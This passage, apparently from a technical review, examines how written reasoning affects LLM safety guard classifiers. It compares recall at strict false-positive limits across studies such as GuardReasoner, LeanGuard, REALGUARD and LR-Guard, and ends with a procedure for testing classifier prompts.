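| AegisSafetyTest (messages) | 86.6% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 22.4% | 53.4% |
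| OpenAI Moderation (messages) | 95.2% | 24.8% | 3.8% | 19.0% | 42.1% |
| BeaverTails (replies) | 71.0% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 8.4% | 30.7% |
| WildGuardTest (replies) | 55.0% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 6.1% | 21.2% |
| SafeRLHF (replies) | 52.7% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| XSTest (replies) | 97.4% | 17.9% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| HarmBench (replies) | 89.0% | 44.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 21.2% |

For users' messages, recall was two to five times the random baseline, so high scores still gave some indication of harm. For replies, recall was mostly near or below the baseline. On XSTest, the model caught 97.4% of harmful replies at the default threshold but none at 1% FPR, because a few harmless replies scored at least as high as any harmful one.

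The distribution of scores fits this explanation. When the trained model reasoned first, most of its scores lay within 0.1 of either end of the scale, even when its verdict was wrong. Many more scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7 when it did not reason, including the scores for many of its wrong verdicts.

Reasoning can lower recall under a strict false-alarm limit without causing more mistakes. The untrained Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless texts when it answered directly. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and added 63 new false alarms, which left 453. An operator who uses the default threshold would welcome that change, but one with a 1% limit on false alarms has to raise the threshold above the scores of most of the remaining 453. If those scores are close to 1, few harmful texts score higher.

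### From 9% to 99% "unsafe"

The token-by-token measurement mentioned earlier shows the confidence appearing during the reasoning. Llama 3 8B gave one harmless message from ToxicChat a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and a 99% probability by the end.

Chegini and colleagues also averaged such curves over all the harmless texts that a model ended up flagging, and the average rose steadily towards certainty for each model they plotted, in both tasks. But these texts were selected because they ended with high scores, so their average would probably rise even if reasoning lowered the scores of just as many other harmless texts. The 705 corrected false alarms show that reasoning often does lower the scores of harmless texts. The curves are therefore only weak evidence that reasoning generally pushes harmless texts towards "unsafe", though they are good evidence that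 mistakes become very confident.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which a model commits to an answer early, and each later token is more likely to support that answer than to oppose it. Confidence then grows with the length of the reasoning, while the chance of being right stays the same. This account is too strong for Llama 3 8B, whose reasoning reversed many wrong verdicts, but it may describe the mistakes that remained.

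The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that read images and text were less confident after longer reasoning. This was probably because harder questions led to longer chains. The models gave an answer a much higher probability when it had already appeared several times in their reasoning. If the reasoning has just included the statement that a message asks for a weapon, a model can easily predict the label "unsafe" from that statement, whether or not it is true.

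### A score from one chain is only one sample

The following argument goes beyond what Chegini and colleagues tested. The score they read is $p(\text{unsafe}\mid x,c)$, where $x$ is the text and $c$ is the chain that the model happened to write. The model's overall probability of answering "unsafe" is an average over all the chains it could have written:

$$p(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(\text{unsafe}\mid x,c)$$

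*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) treats reasoning in the same way, as a hidden step to average over, in a method for choosing answers.

Suppose that 30% of a model's reasoning chains about a harmless text end in "unsafe", and that after each chain the model assigns nearly all the probability to the label the chain reached. The average score over many chains is then about 0.3, which is sensible for a doubtful text. But a single chain gives a score near 1 three times in ten and near 0 otherwise. If one harmless text in 20 is like this, about 1.5% of all harmless texts will score near 1 in any one run, which exceeds a 1% limit on false alarms.

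Averaging several chains should help with such texts. Suppose the operator draws five chains and flags a text only if all five end in "unsafe". This rule flags the doubtful text with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.2%, and a harmful text for which 95% of chains end in "unsafe" with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%.

Averaging may help little in practice, because many models rarely change their verdicts. When Na drew five chains for each item from a guard trained to reason, two chains for the same text item disagreed only 2.5% of the time. For the doubtful text above, two chains would disagree $2\times0.3\times0.7=42\%$ of the time, so at most about 6% of texts could be like it. That would still be enough to push the FPR above a 1% limit. But averaging cannot remove a false alarm that nearly every chain repeats, and a model with a 15% FPR and few changed verdicts must have many such false alarms.

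Averaging five chains whose scores are each near 0 or 1 also gives only about six different values, so many texts would remain tied. Drawing more chains would give a finer scale but take much more compute.

No published experiment seems to have averaged scores over several reasoning chains and measured recall at 1% FPR on harmful text. The closest evidence comes from general grading of answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared a judge's most probable grade with the average of all possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With the average, direct grading beat grading with reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, as one would expect if reasoning removes useful uncertainty from the probabilities.

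### When reasoning raises recall

The effect depends on how many false alarms remain after reasoning. On CovidQA, one of the hallucination datasets, thinking raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%. Its FPR with thinking was 2.4% at the default threshold, so meeting the 1% limit meant removing just over half of the false alarms. On PubMedQA, where its FPR with thinking was 27.6% at the default threshold, thinking lowered recall at 1% FPR from 54.0% to 23.6%.

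K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1 also did better with reasoning on CovidQA, but Lynx 8B's recall was lower with reasoning (57.4%) than without it (68.8%).

Reasoning also compares better with direct verdicts when more false alarms are allowed. In hallucination detection, Lynx 8B was 11.1 points worse with reasoning at 1% FPR, 0.8 points worse at 3% and 1.5 points better at 5%. For harmful text, the gap between reasoning and direct verdicts narrowed more slowly. The trained Llama 3 8B was 26 points worse with reasoning at 1% FPR, 23 at 3% and 17 at 5%, and all nine models still did better with direct verdicts at 5%.

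The title of the October 2025 preprint used "can hurt" to describe reasoning's effect on recall, and the version published at the EACL conference in March 2026 changed this to "hurts". "Can hurt" is more accurate, given the exceptions. The models tested had between 1 and 70 billion parameters and came from 2024 and 2025, so their exact drops in recall are weak evidence of how much recall the models of late 2026 would lose.

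### Results from 2026

Newer models still produce bunched scores. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested several on 3,195 requests and 4,338 replies, using token scores and a 5% FPR limit. The table covers four models at their highest reasoning effort. The default recall is calculated from the published F1 scores and false alarms, and the last column applies the formula for a random order.

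| Model | Texts | Default FPR | Default recall | Recall at 5% FPR | If order were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Requests | 8.6% | 87% | 46.6% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Requests | 11.1% | 88% | 51.2% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Requests | 7.7% | 82% | 66.1% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Requests | 4.8% | 65% | 66.1% | Already below 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Replies | 12.8% | 94% | 31.0% | 37% |
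| GLM-5.3-Flash | Replies | 11.0% | 92% | 48.3% | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Replies | 12.2% | 90% | 39.5% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Replies | 10.1% | 68% | 35.4% | 34% |

Recall on replies was again close to what a random order would give. DeepSeek caught 94% of harmful replies at its default threshold, but only 31% when the threshold allowed at most 5% false alarms. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b lost no recall on requests, because its default false alarm rate was already below the limit.

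Ovalle and colleagues tested lower reasoning effort rather than no reasoning, and the results were mixed, so they do not show that switching reasoning off would have been better. Less effort raised Qwen3.8's recall on replies at 5% FPR from 39.5% to 57.2%, and DeepSeek's from 31.0% to 38.6%. But it lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's recall from 51.2% to 41.2% on requests and from 48.3% to 39.6% on replies. GLM-5.3-Flash's low-effort run was the closest to a test with reasoning off, because the model wrote only 20 tokens per item on average, compared with 930 at maximum effort.

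GLM's result is the clearest recent evidence against a general rule that reasoning lowers recall under a strict limit on false alarms. However, the limit was 5%, and reasoning might still lower recall at 1%. Ovalle and colleagues also built the system that performed best in their comparison, a classifier that writes no text, and they made the test set, using three language models to label the replies.

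Two studies of guards trained to reason found large losses in recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) measured 10.1% recall for such a guard, against 44.8% for a smaller classifier without reasoning. Na also tested another guard, which reads images as well as text, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1.

The way a model learns to reason may affect how strongly its scores bunch. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that, on long science questions, scores from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed more spread out than those from gpt-oss and Magistral. The paper suggests that models trained to weigh several options keep more uncertainty in their scores, though it did not test this by varying the training. Scores can also bunch when a model compares answers instead of judging whether each is right or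 wrong. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), most token probabilities from a judge that compared pairs of answers were above 0.8 or below 0.2.

### Recall at 1% FPR is low without reasoning too

Guard models that give direct verdicts also lose much of their recall under a strict limit on false alarms. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares its own guard, trained on text about finance, medicine and law, with others. The table gives averages over public test sets.

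| Guard | Messages: F1 | Messages: recall at 1% FPR | Messages: recall at 5% FPR | Replies: F1 | Replies: recall at 1% FPR | Replies: recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 85.7% | 58.1% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 30.7% | 55.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9% | 48.2% | 67.6% | 66.8% | 32.0% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 84.2% | 44.6% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 28.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5% | 36.3% | 62.9% | 67.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |
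| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.4% | 35.3% | 61.2% | 58.0% | 18.6% | 37.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 75.5% | 22.9% | 53.2% | 65.3% | 6.1% | 27.2% |

A guard model with a good F1 can still have low recall when few false alarms are allowed. WildGuard beat Llama Guard 3 on F1 by 5 points for messages and 12 for replies, but had lower recall on both at a 1% false positive rate. On one dataset, Aegis 2.0, WildGuard's recall on messages at that rate was only 4.6%.

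Compared with these figures, the trained Llama 3 8B's recall is ordinary without reasoning (40.0%) and poor with it (13.8%). This comparison is rough because the two studies used different mixtures of datasets.

Some of the low recall probably comes from the test sets' labels. Ovalle and colleagues used DeepSeek and GLM to check ten public test sets against their company's policy. Both models disagreed with the "harmless" label on 99 of 3,008 requests and 142 of 4,319 replies, about 3.3% of each. A classifier that gave those items high scores would exceed a 1% false-alarm limit even if it made no other mistakes. Both models disagreed with the label on 41 of 329 replies (12%) in HarmBench, where the trained Llama 3 8B had zero recall on replies with reasoning.

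The two models applied a different policy from the original annotators, so their disagreement with the labels doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Disputed labels also affect direct verdicts, so they cannot by themselves explain why reasoning did worse on the same items. But they make small differences at 1% FPR hard to trust, because that limit allows only three false alarms on XSTest and HarmBench.

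### Averaging the scores from both modes

Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the two scores, with equal weight, recovered much of the lost recall. The combined score is

$$\bar s=\frac{s_{\text{direct}}+s_{\text{reasoning}}}{2}$$

Averaging the direct and reasoning scores can separate texts that are tied after reasoning. If two texts both score 1.00 after reasoning but have direct scores of 0.90 and 0.20, their averages are 0.95 and 0.60. Rescaling the reasoning scores would leave them tied. With averaging, the reasoning score roughly determines which texts rank near the top, and the direct score puts those texts in order.

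The paper presents this remedy mainly for hallucination detection. For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, the average had 79.2% recall at 1% FPR, compared with 70.6% with thinking and 26.6% without it. On the other hallucination datasets, the average roughly matched or beat the better of the two modes.

For harmful text, results are available only for the five ordinary models, and combining the modes helped less. Recall at 1% FPR ranged from 3.1 points below direct verdicts to 1.3 points above them, and accuracy was at most one point below the better mode. An operator who cares only about recall at 1% FPR would have gained almost nothing over direct verdicts. Combining the modes makes more sense for an operator who needs the reasoning anyway, for example to explain decisions to reviewers, because the direct score takes little extra computation.

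### Asking for certainty before flagging

The second remedy adds a sentence to the classifier prompt telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least a given percentage certain. The researchers tried certainty levels from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, a level of 90% raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR with thinking from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Recall for direct verdicts improved less or stayed about the same.

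The instruction, unlike a correction applied to finished scores, can change what the model concludes while it reasons. If the model concludes that a doubtful message is "safe" because it is not certain enough, that message no longer has a score near 1. This can work even if the stated level of certainty doesn't match a real probability. Operators should therefore test the effect of "90%" rather than assume that nine out of ten flagged messages will be harmful.

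Even with the certainty instruction, thinking did worse overall than direct verdicts. QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat was 40.1% with thinking and the instruction, below its 49.7% without thinking in the main experiment. K2-Think's 55.0% was above its 49.4% without thinking, but the two experiments are only roughly comparable. With thinking on and no certainty instruction, K2-Think's recall was 31.8% in the main experiment and 35.9% in this one, so a difference of a few points may mean little.

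Asking QwQ-32B for a confidence number as well as a label had a similar effect. With thinking, its average recall at 1% FPR from token scores was 16.8%, compared with 8.1% in the main experiment. Without thinking, it was 30.6%, compared with 31.7%. The wording of the prompt therefore seems to matter more under a strict false-alarm limit when this model reasons, and results from a single prompt may overstate or understate how much reasoning lowers recall.

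## Guards trained to reason, and whether the reasoning decides the verdict

Some guard models are trained to write out their reasoning before every verdict, so the prompt doesn't have to ask for it. Their developers report that these models are more accurate than older guards. But in tests that remove only the reasoning, accuracy on standard test sets drops little or not at all. Training on written reasoning can still improve a guard that later gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning.

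### How a guard learns to reason

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guards with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, starting from Llama models. Each guard decides whether the user's message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The training had three steps:

1. GPT-4o received 127,544 labelled examples and wrote reasoning for each one, 3.6 steps long on average. It saw the correct labels before it wrote.
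2. The guard learned to reproduce the reasoning and then the labels.
3. The guard answered the training examples several times with some randomness. When it got an example right in some attempts and wrong in others, the researchers trained it to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

If $x$ is the item, $R$ the reasoning and $y$ the labels, the second step minimises

$$-\log p(R,y\mid x)=-\log p(R\mid x)-\log p(y\mid x,R)$$

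The reasoning is much longer than the labels, so most of this step consists of learning to imitate GPT-4o's text.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a correct output $o^+$ and an incorrect output $o^-$, each including its reasoning, it minimises

$$-\alpha\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(o^+)}{p_0(o^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p(o^-)}{p_0(o^-)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before this step, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from $p_0$. The loss falls as the correct output becomes more probable and the incorrect one less probable. The weight $\alpha$ is larger for examples that the guard usually got wrong.

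### Why its lead doesn't show that reasoning helped

The 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 81.1% on users' messages, against 78.0% for WildGuard and 68.5% for Llama Guard 3. But these guards also differ in their base models and training data. WildGuard started from a Mistral model and was trained on only one of GuardReasoner's four data sources.

The scores on individual test sets suggest that the training data mattered more than the reasoning. GuardReasoner beat WildGuard by 8.0 points on ToxicChat, which supplies 41% of the test messages. That adds 3.3 points to the average, slightly more than GuardReasoner's overall lead. On WildGuard's own test set, the two guards were within 0.3 points of each other. GuardReasoner was trained on 2,801 ToxicChat examples, so familiarity with such messages could explain its lead.

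### Removing only the reasoning

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na trained models on GuardReasoner's data either to write the reasoning and then the labels, or to write only the labels. Both versions used the same data, base model and training schedule. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over the three questions that GuardReasoner answers and over three training runs.

| Base model | Reasoning, then labels | Labels only |
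|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base (220 million parameters) | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (395 million parameters) | – | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference is well within the variation between training runs. T5 did much worse with reasoning, but a model that small may write poor reasoning, and Na gives this result less weight.

One pass through the data may also be too little for a model to learn to reason well. The published 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which had the full training including DPO, scored 82.05. This is 0.63 points above the label-only Llama, so the full training brought at most a small gain. Na concludes that reasoning doesn't help at 3 billion parameters either, but the evidence is weaker because the study compared the published 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner with ModernBERT, not with a label-only version of the same model.

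ModernBERT is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once and outputs a number for each label. Na released the trained version as LeanGuard. If a reasoning guard writes $T$ tokens before its verdict, Na estimates the ratio of computing costs as

$$\frac{\text{cost of reasoning guard}}{\text{cost of encoder}}\gtrsim(T+1)\times\frac{\text{parameters of guard}}{\text{parameters of encoder}}$$

With 100 tokens and the 1.24-billion-parameter Llama, the formula gives a ratio of about 320, which Na describes more cautiously as roughly 100. The formula assumes the model reprocesses the whole text for every new token. Models normally store their earlier calculations, so the real ratio should be lower.

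LeanGuard, a small classifier, had 44.8% recall at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. The two guards have different designs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Learning from reasoning without writing it

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, ran a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained a guard to answer with or without reasoning, depending on a marker in the prompt. Half of its training examples included reasoning. The table gives F1 on standard safety test sets and on two tests with custom policies.

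| Training | Verdict | Standard test sets | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Direct | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Full reasoning | After reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| One-sentence reasoning | After reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Both modes | Direct | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 |
| Both modes | After reasoning | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 |

On the standard test sets, the two-mode guard scored the same with and without reasoning, and both modes beat the guard trained on labels only. The gain therefore seems to have come from training on written reasoning rather than from writing it out before each verdict. Alderete and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small model to give reasons after its verdicts.

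The results differ on CoSA, whose policies can contradict the usual idea of harm, for example by allowing slurs in a game. Reasoning raised the two-mode guard's F1 there from 0.832 to 0.865. Alloula and colleagues found that judges often ignore policies of this kind, so working through the written rules could plausibly change the verdict here. A single sentence of reasoning was enough on the standard test sets, but it lost most of the gain on CoSA. The scores are averages over repeated outputs from each trained guard, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

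*DT-Guard* (2026) applies the same idea to a guard with 4 billion parameters. The guard learns from written intents and reasoning but gives its verdicts directly. Its average F1 was 0.878, compared with 0.858 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The paper attributes the gain to matching the kind of training to each example's difficulty, not to adding reasoning everywhere.

### Does the guard decide before it reasons?

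Na argues that GuardReasoner has effectively reached its verdict before it writes the reasoning, which then only justifies it. As evidence, Na reports that the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs when the guard regenerated its reasoning several times. Na also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to recognise the verdict at the end of the reasoning. The probe's average confidence was about 0.67 both there and at an early token of the reasoning.

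Stable verdicts are weak evidence for this claim, because useful reasoning would also produce them. A person who multiplies two large numbers on paper gets the same answer each time, but could not have got it without the paper. Let $d(x)$ be the guard's direct verdict on item $x$, and $v(x,c)$ its verdict after a chain of reasoning $c$. Resampling measures how often two chains lead to different verdicts:

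$$P\big[v(x,c)\neq v(x,c')\big]$$

The effect of reasoning is how often the verdict after reasoning differs from the direct one:

$$P\big[v(x,c)\neq d(x)\big]$$

Resampling a guard's reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often reasoning changes its verdicts. When two chains of reasoning reach different verdicts, at least one must differ from the guard's direct answer, so reasoning changes verdicts at least half as often as two chains disagree. The effect could be much larger. Suppose a guard flags 150 of 1,000 harmless messages when it answers directly, and its reasoning reliably clears 100 of them. Resampling would change no verdicts, even though reasoning had changed 10% of the 1,000.

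The probe has a similar weakness. Its earliest reading came after the guard had begun to reason, so it doesn't show what the guard would have answered before that. The average can also stay at 0.67 while individual items move in opposite directions. And a probe can find signs of harm in the model's internal state before the model has used them to reach a verdict. For example, a message about making a bomb probably produces such signs from the start, whatever role the reasoning plays later.

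A stronger test gives the same guard the same items with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues' trained Llama 3 8B was 3.7 percentage points more accurate with reasoning, so reasoning must have changed at least 3.7% of its verdicts. But that guard was trained on examples with reasoning, so skipping it may have made its direct verdicts less accurate. The two-mode guard is a fairer test because it was trained both ways. Its F1 scores were equal in the two modes, so reasoning brought no overall benefit on the standard test sets, though individual verdicts may still have changed in both directions.

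### Evidence from refusals

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* applies both kinds of test to refusal rather than classification. The four models tested, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, either helped with a request or refused it. Developers train models specifically to refuse some requests, so refusing may depend less on reasoning than judging someone else's text does.

The researchers trained a probe on each model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88% within the harmful and harmless sets of requests. The text of that token was almost useless for the prediction, so the information came from how the model had processed the request.

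They then compared the same requests with thinking on and off, sampling 32 replies in each condition. Thinking changed the majority decision for 3–30% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests, even though a probe could predict most outcomes at the start.

The changes did not make any model better overall. Three models became more willing to help with both harmful and harmless requests, and gpt-oss-20b became less willing to help with either. Reasoning can evidently change a model's decisions without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Ye and colleagues found a similar shift in most of their hate speech tests.

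### Training a guard to state the user's intent

Ferrao and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B on their difficult AIMS prompts, report the strongest results in favour of written reasoning. In supervised training, the version that learned to write only a label had an F1 of 0.668 on the two validation sets, compared with 0.750 for the version that learned to write the user's intent before the label.

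The small amount of training data may explain why this gain is so much larger than those in the other studies. AIMS has 1,724 annotations, 80% of them for training, while Na used more than 127,000 examples. A sentence about the user's goal gives the model much more information about each example than a label does, which should matter most when there are few examples. Sreedhar and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a guard trained on reasoning for only 500 examples came within 1.3 points of one trained on the full dataset.

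Ferrao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the ones that earn a higher reward. Its answers contained reasoning, an intent and a label. The full reward was a product:

$$\text{reward}=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{label}}\times R_{\text{length}}\times R_{\text{intent}}$$

A wrong label made the whole reward zero. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, judged whether the stated intent matched the one a person had written. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version rewarded only for the format and the label. The table gives F1 on five test sets.

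| Test set | Supervised training | Reward for label | Reward for label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| XSTest | 0.908 | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| ToxicChat | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.728 | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.836 |

More than half of the improvement in the average from 0.792 to 0.836 came without any reward for faithful intents. Adding that reward raised the average by another 0.018, with large gains on XSTest and ToxicChat and a loss on Aegis 2.0. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages without and with the reward overlap slightly (0.807–0.830 and 0.824–0.847).

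Those intervals don't include the variation between training runs, which can matter just as much. Ferrao and colleagues trained ten versions with DPO on wrong intents. The version they selected scored 0.812, while the average of the ten was 0.795. That difference of 0.017 is nearly as large as the gain from rewarding intents.

Both reinforcement-learning versions wrote reasoning and an intent, so comparing them shows only the value of rewarding faithful intents. Measuring the value of reasoning would require a version trained with the same method to give direct verdicts.

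### Why the AIMS results differ from LeanGuard's

Both studies used WildGuardTest, ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and versions of XSTest and Aegis, so harder test items can't be the main reason. But the training items in AIMS were harder. Learning what the user wants is probably more useful for difficult prompts than for plain requests, where the wording already shows whether the request is harmful.

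The reasoning also comes from different sources. GPT-4o was given the correct labels when it wrote GuardReasoner's reasoning, so it could write reasoning to justify them. The AIMS annotators saw only the prompt and had to work out the user's aim. That might make their descriptions more useful, but human authorship doesn't seem essential. Ferrao and colleagues also trained small models on larger models' reasoning, in 12 combinations. Including an intent beat reasoning alone in nine of them, with human-written intents doing best in six and model-written intents in three.

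Reinforcement learning may matter most, because rewarding a guard for correct labels can teach it to favour reasoning that leads to them. Supervised training teaches a guard to imitate someone else's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning helps it find the right label. Na's controlled comparison covered only supervised training, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from reasoning learned through reinforcement.

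Even so, a correct statement of intent doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. The reinforcement-learning model corrected 71 of the supervised model's false alarms on ToxicChat. In six of these cases, the two models described the user's intent in largely the same words but gave opposite labels. The supervised model had apparently identified the intent correctly but still flagged the request because of alarming words in it.

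### A guard for images and text

Na also built ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard for images and text that outputs no reasoning, and compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard trained on the same data.

| | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, F1 | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| Users' messages, F1 | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| Text messages only, F1 | 77.8% | 78.7% |
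| Harmful-image test, F1 | 65.5% | 70.9% |
| Median time per verdict | 0.07 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The reasoning guard's lead on users' messages came mostly from images. Na suggests that both guards perceive images poorly because the part of each model that reads them wasn't trained, but a shared weakness can't explain why one guard does better. The lead could come from the reasoning guard's larger size, its different base model or the reasoning itself. Resampling the reasoning changed 7.8% of its verdicts on images and 2.5% on text, so the reasoning may well matter more for images. Na acknowledges that the study isn't a controlled test of reasoning.

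ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a reply after each sentence while the main model is still writing it. In Na's test, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they were finished, usually very early. At the same threshold, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies, which would be far too many for most chat services.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Some recent guards are designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing the reasoning out. At each step, a language model computes a list of numbers called its hidden state. It normally uses this state to choose a token, which becomes its next input. The guard in *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the hidden state itself as the next input, and repeats this until it gives its labels.

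Training starts from a finished GuardReasoner model and replaces the written reasoning in three stages, one for each of the guard's three questions. The table compares the resulting model with GuardReasoner. F1 is averaged over the three questions, and the times are per item when the guard processes eight items together.

| Size | GuardReasoner, F1 | REALGUARD, F1 | GuardReasoner, time | REALGUARD, time |
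|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.7% | 82.9% | 425 ms | 27 ms |
| 3B | 82.5% | 84.3% | 622 ms | 49 ms |
| 8B | 84.0% | 84.9% | 792 ms | 57 ms |

REALGUARD had more training than GuardReasoner, so this table alone doesn't show that hidden reasoning is better. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore gave other copies of GuardReasoner further training, either with written reasoning or with labels only. The next table averages their F1 scores for the two questions about harm and leaves out the one about refusals.

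| Size | Labels only | Written reasoning | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 79.0% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| 3B | 80.7% | 79.9% | 81.3% |
| 8B | 80.7% | 80.7% | 82.4% |

Written reasoning was no better than labels alone at any model size. This extends Na's result to larger models, although the label-only versions had already learned to reason before their further training. Written reasoning did help the guards recognise refusals, by 1 to 2 points.

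Hidden states did best at every size, but by less than a point in the two smaller models. Each figure comes from a single training run. The 8-billion-parameter guard used only 1.6 hidden steps per item on average, so any gain did not come from long reasoning. Qwen3Guard 8B, which doesn't reason, scored 84.5% on all three questions in loose mode and took 64 milliseconds, close to REALGUARD in both score and time.

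*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which learns from a teacher guard. The teacher writes a harmless interpretation of the message, then a harmful one, then a comparison of the two. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 special tokens after the message, which it reads in one pass. It is trained so that its hidden states at those tokens resemble the teacher's hidden states for the three pieces of text.

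When both models had trained on data from the same source, the student, LR-Guard, had a higher F1 than its teacher on Aegis 2.0 (88.0% against 87.2%) and ToxicChat (83.7% against 82.3%), and a slightly lower one on WildGuardMix (88.9% against 89.1%). On single items, LR-Guard took 505 milliseconds and its teacher took 9,821. LR-Guard spent much of that time listing the words that made a message unsafe, and needed only 70 milliseconds to give a verdict alone.

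Islam and colleagues also tested directly whether the hidden states affect the verdict. For each message, they replaced the states at the 32 tokens with those from another message. States from a message with the same label raised the guard's confidence in the correct label on average, while states from a message with the opposite label generally lowered it. This is better evidence of influence than resampling because it changes the states themselves and measures the effect on the verdict. It doesn't show that the guard compares two interpretations in those states, because the 32 tokens come after the message and their states may simply carry a verdict that the guard computed while processing it.

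Ferrao and colleagues ran a similar test on written text. They held different descriptions of the user's intent fixed, and some of those descriptions led to the wrong label.

### Written reasoning as a record

Written reasoning can be useful even if it never changes a verdict. When a user appeals a blocked message, the reviewer can start from the guard's reasoning. If the guard wrote that the user asked how to hurt a neighbour, but the message was about a neighbour's dog, the reviewer can see the mistake at once. Developers can also search the reasoning for rules that the guard often misapplies.

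The written reasoning may still not show what decided the verdict. GuardReasoner learned from explanations that GPT-4o wrote when it already had the correct labels, so its training rewards a convincing argument for a label whether or not that argument affected the decision. Alderete and colleagues' model gave reasons that nearly always supported its verdicts, including the wrong ones.

REALGUARD's results show that a plausible explanation proves little about how a guard reached its verdict. A separate small model writes the explanations on request, using the conversation and the guard's hidden states. A language model acting as evaluator rated 87.7% of the explanations for the largest guard acceptable. When the explaining model saw only the conversation, 83.8% were still acceptable, so most of the apparent quality came from explaining the text well rather than from information about the guard's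 judgement. Liu, Li and colleagues themselves warn that a fluent explanation can support an incorrect decision.

After giving a verdict, LR-Guard can also produce reasoning that closely resembles its teacher's, but the resemblance doesn't show that LR-Guard reached its verdict in the same way. Producing explanations only on request saves time, since each REALGUARD explanation takes about a quarter of a second and most verdicts never need one. Whoever handles an appeal should still compare the original message with the policy, because someone who checks only the explanation could approve a wrong verdict with a convincing explanation.

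## Designing and testing a classifier prompt that holds up

A classifier's written reasoning can't prove that its verdicts are right, so an operator has to test the prompt on labelled items. The procedure below needs three separate groups of items: a development set for comparing prompts, a large sample of the service's harmless traffic for setting the threshold, and a test set that nobody uses until the end.

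1. Write the policy, with examples from both sides of the boundary. Where the policy is silent, the model has to guess what its author meant, and small changes in wording can alter the guess.
2. Fix the labels, and decide how to count outputs with no readable verdict. Someone who decides this after seeing the results can pick the rule that favours a preferred prompt.
3. Write several paraphrases of the prompt, and ask the question both ways ("Is this harmful?" and "Is this safe?"). Large differences between them suggest that the policy needs another rule or example.
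4. Compare direct and reasoned verdicts on the same items, because reasoning helps some models and hurts others. The comparison should use recall at the false positive rate (FPR) that the service can accept, since accuracy can rise while that recall falls.
5. Set the threshold on harmless traffic from the service itself. A threshold taken from another collection of messages can easily produce two or three times as many false alarms as planned.
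6. Run the chosen prompt once on the test set. If the operator tries several prompts there and keeps the best, its score will be partly luck.
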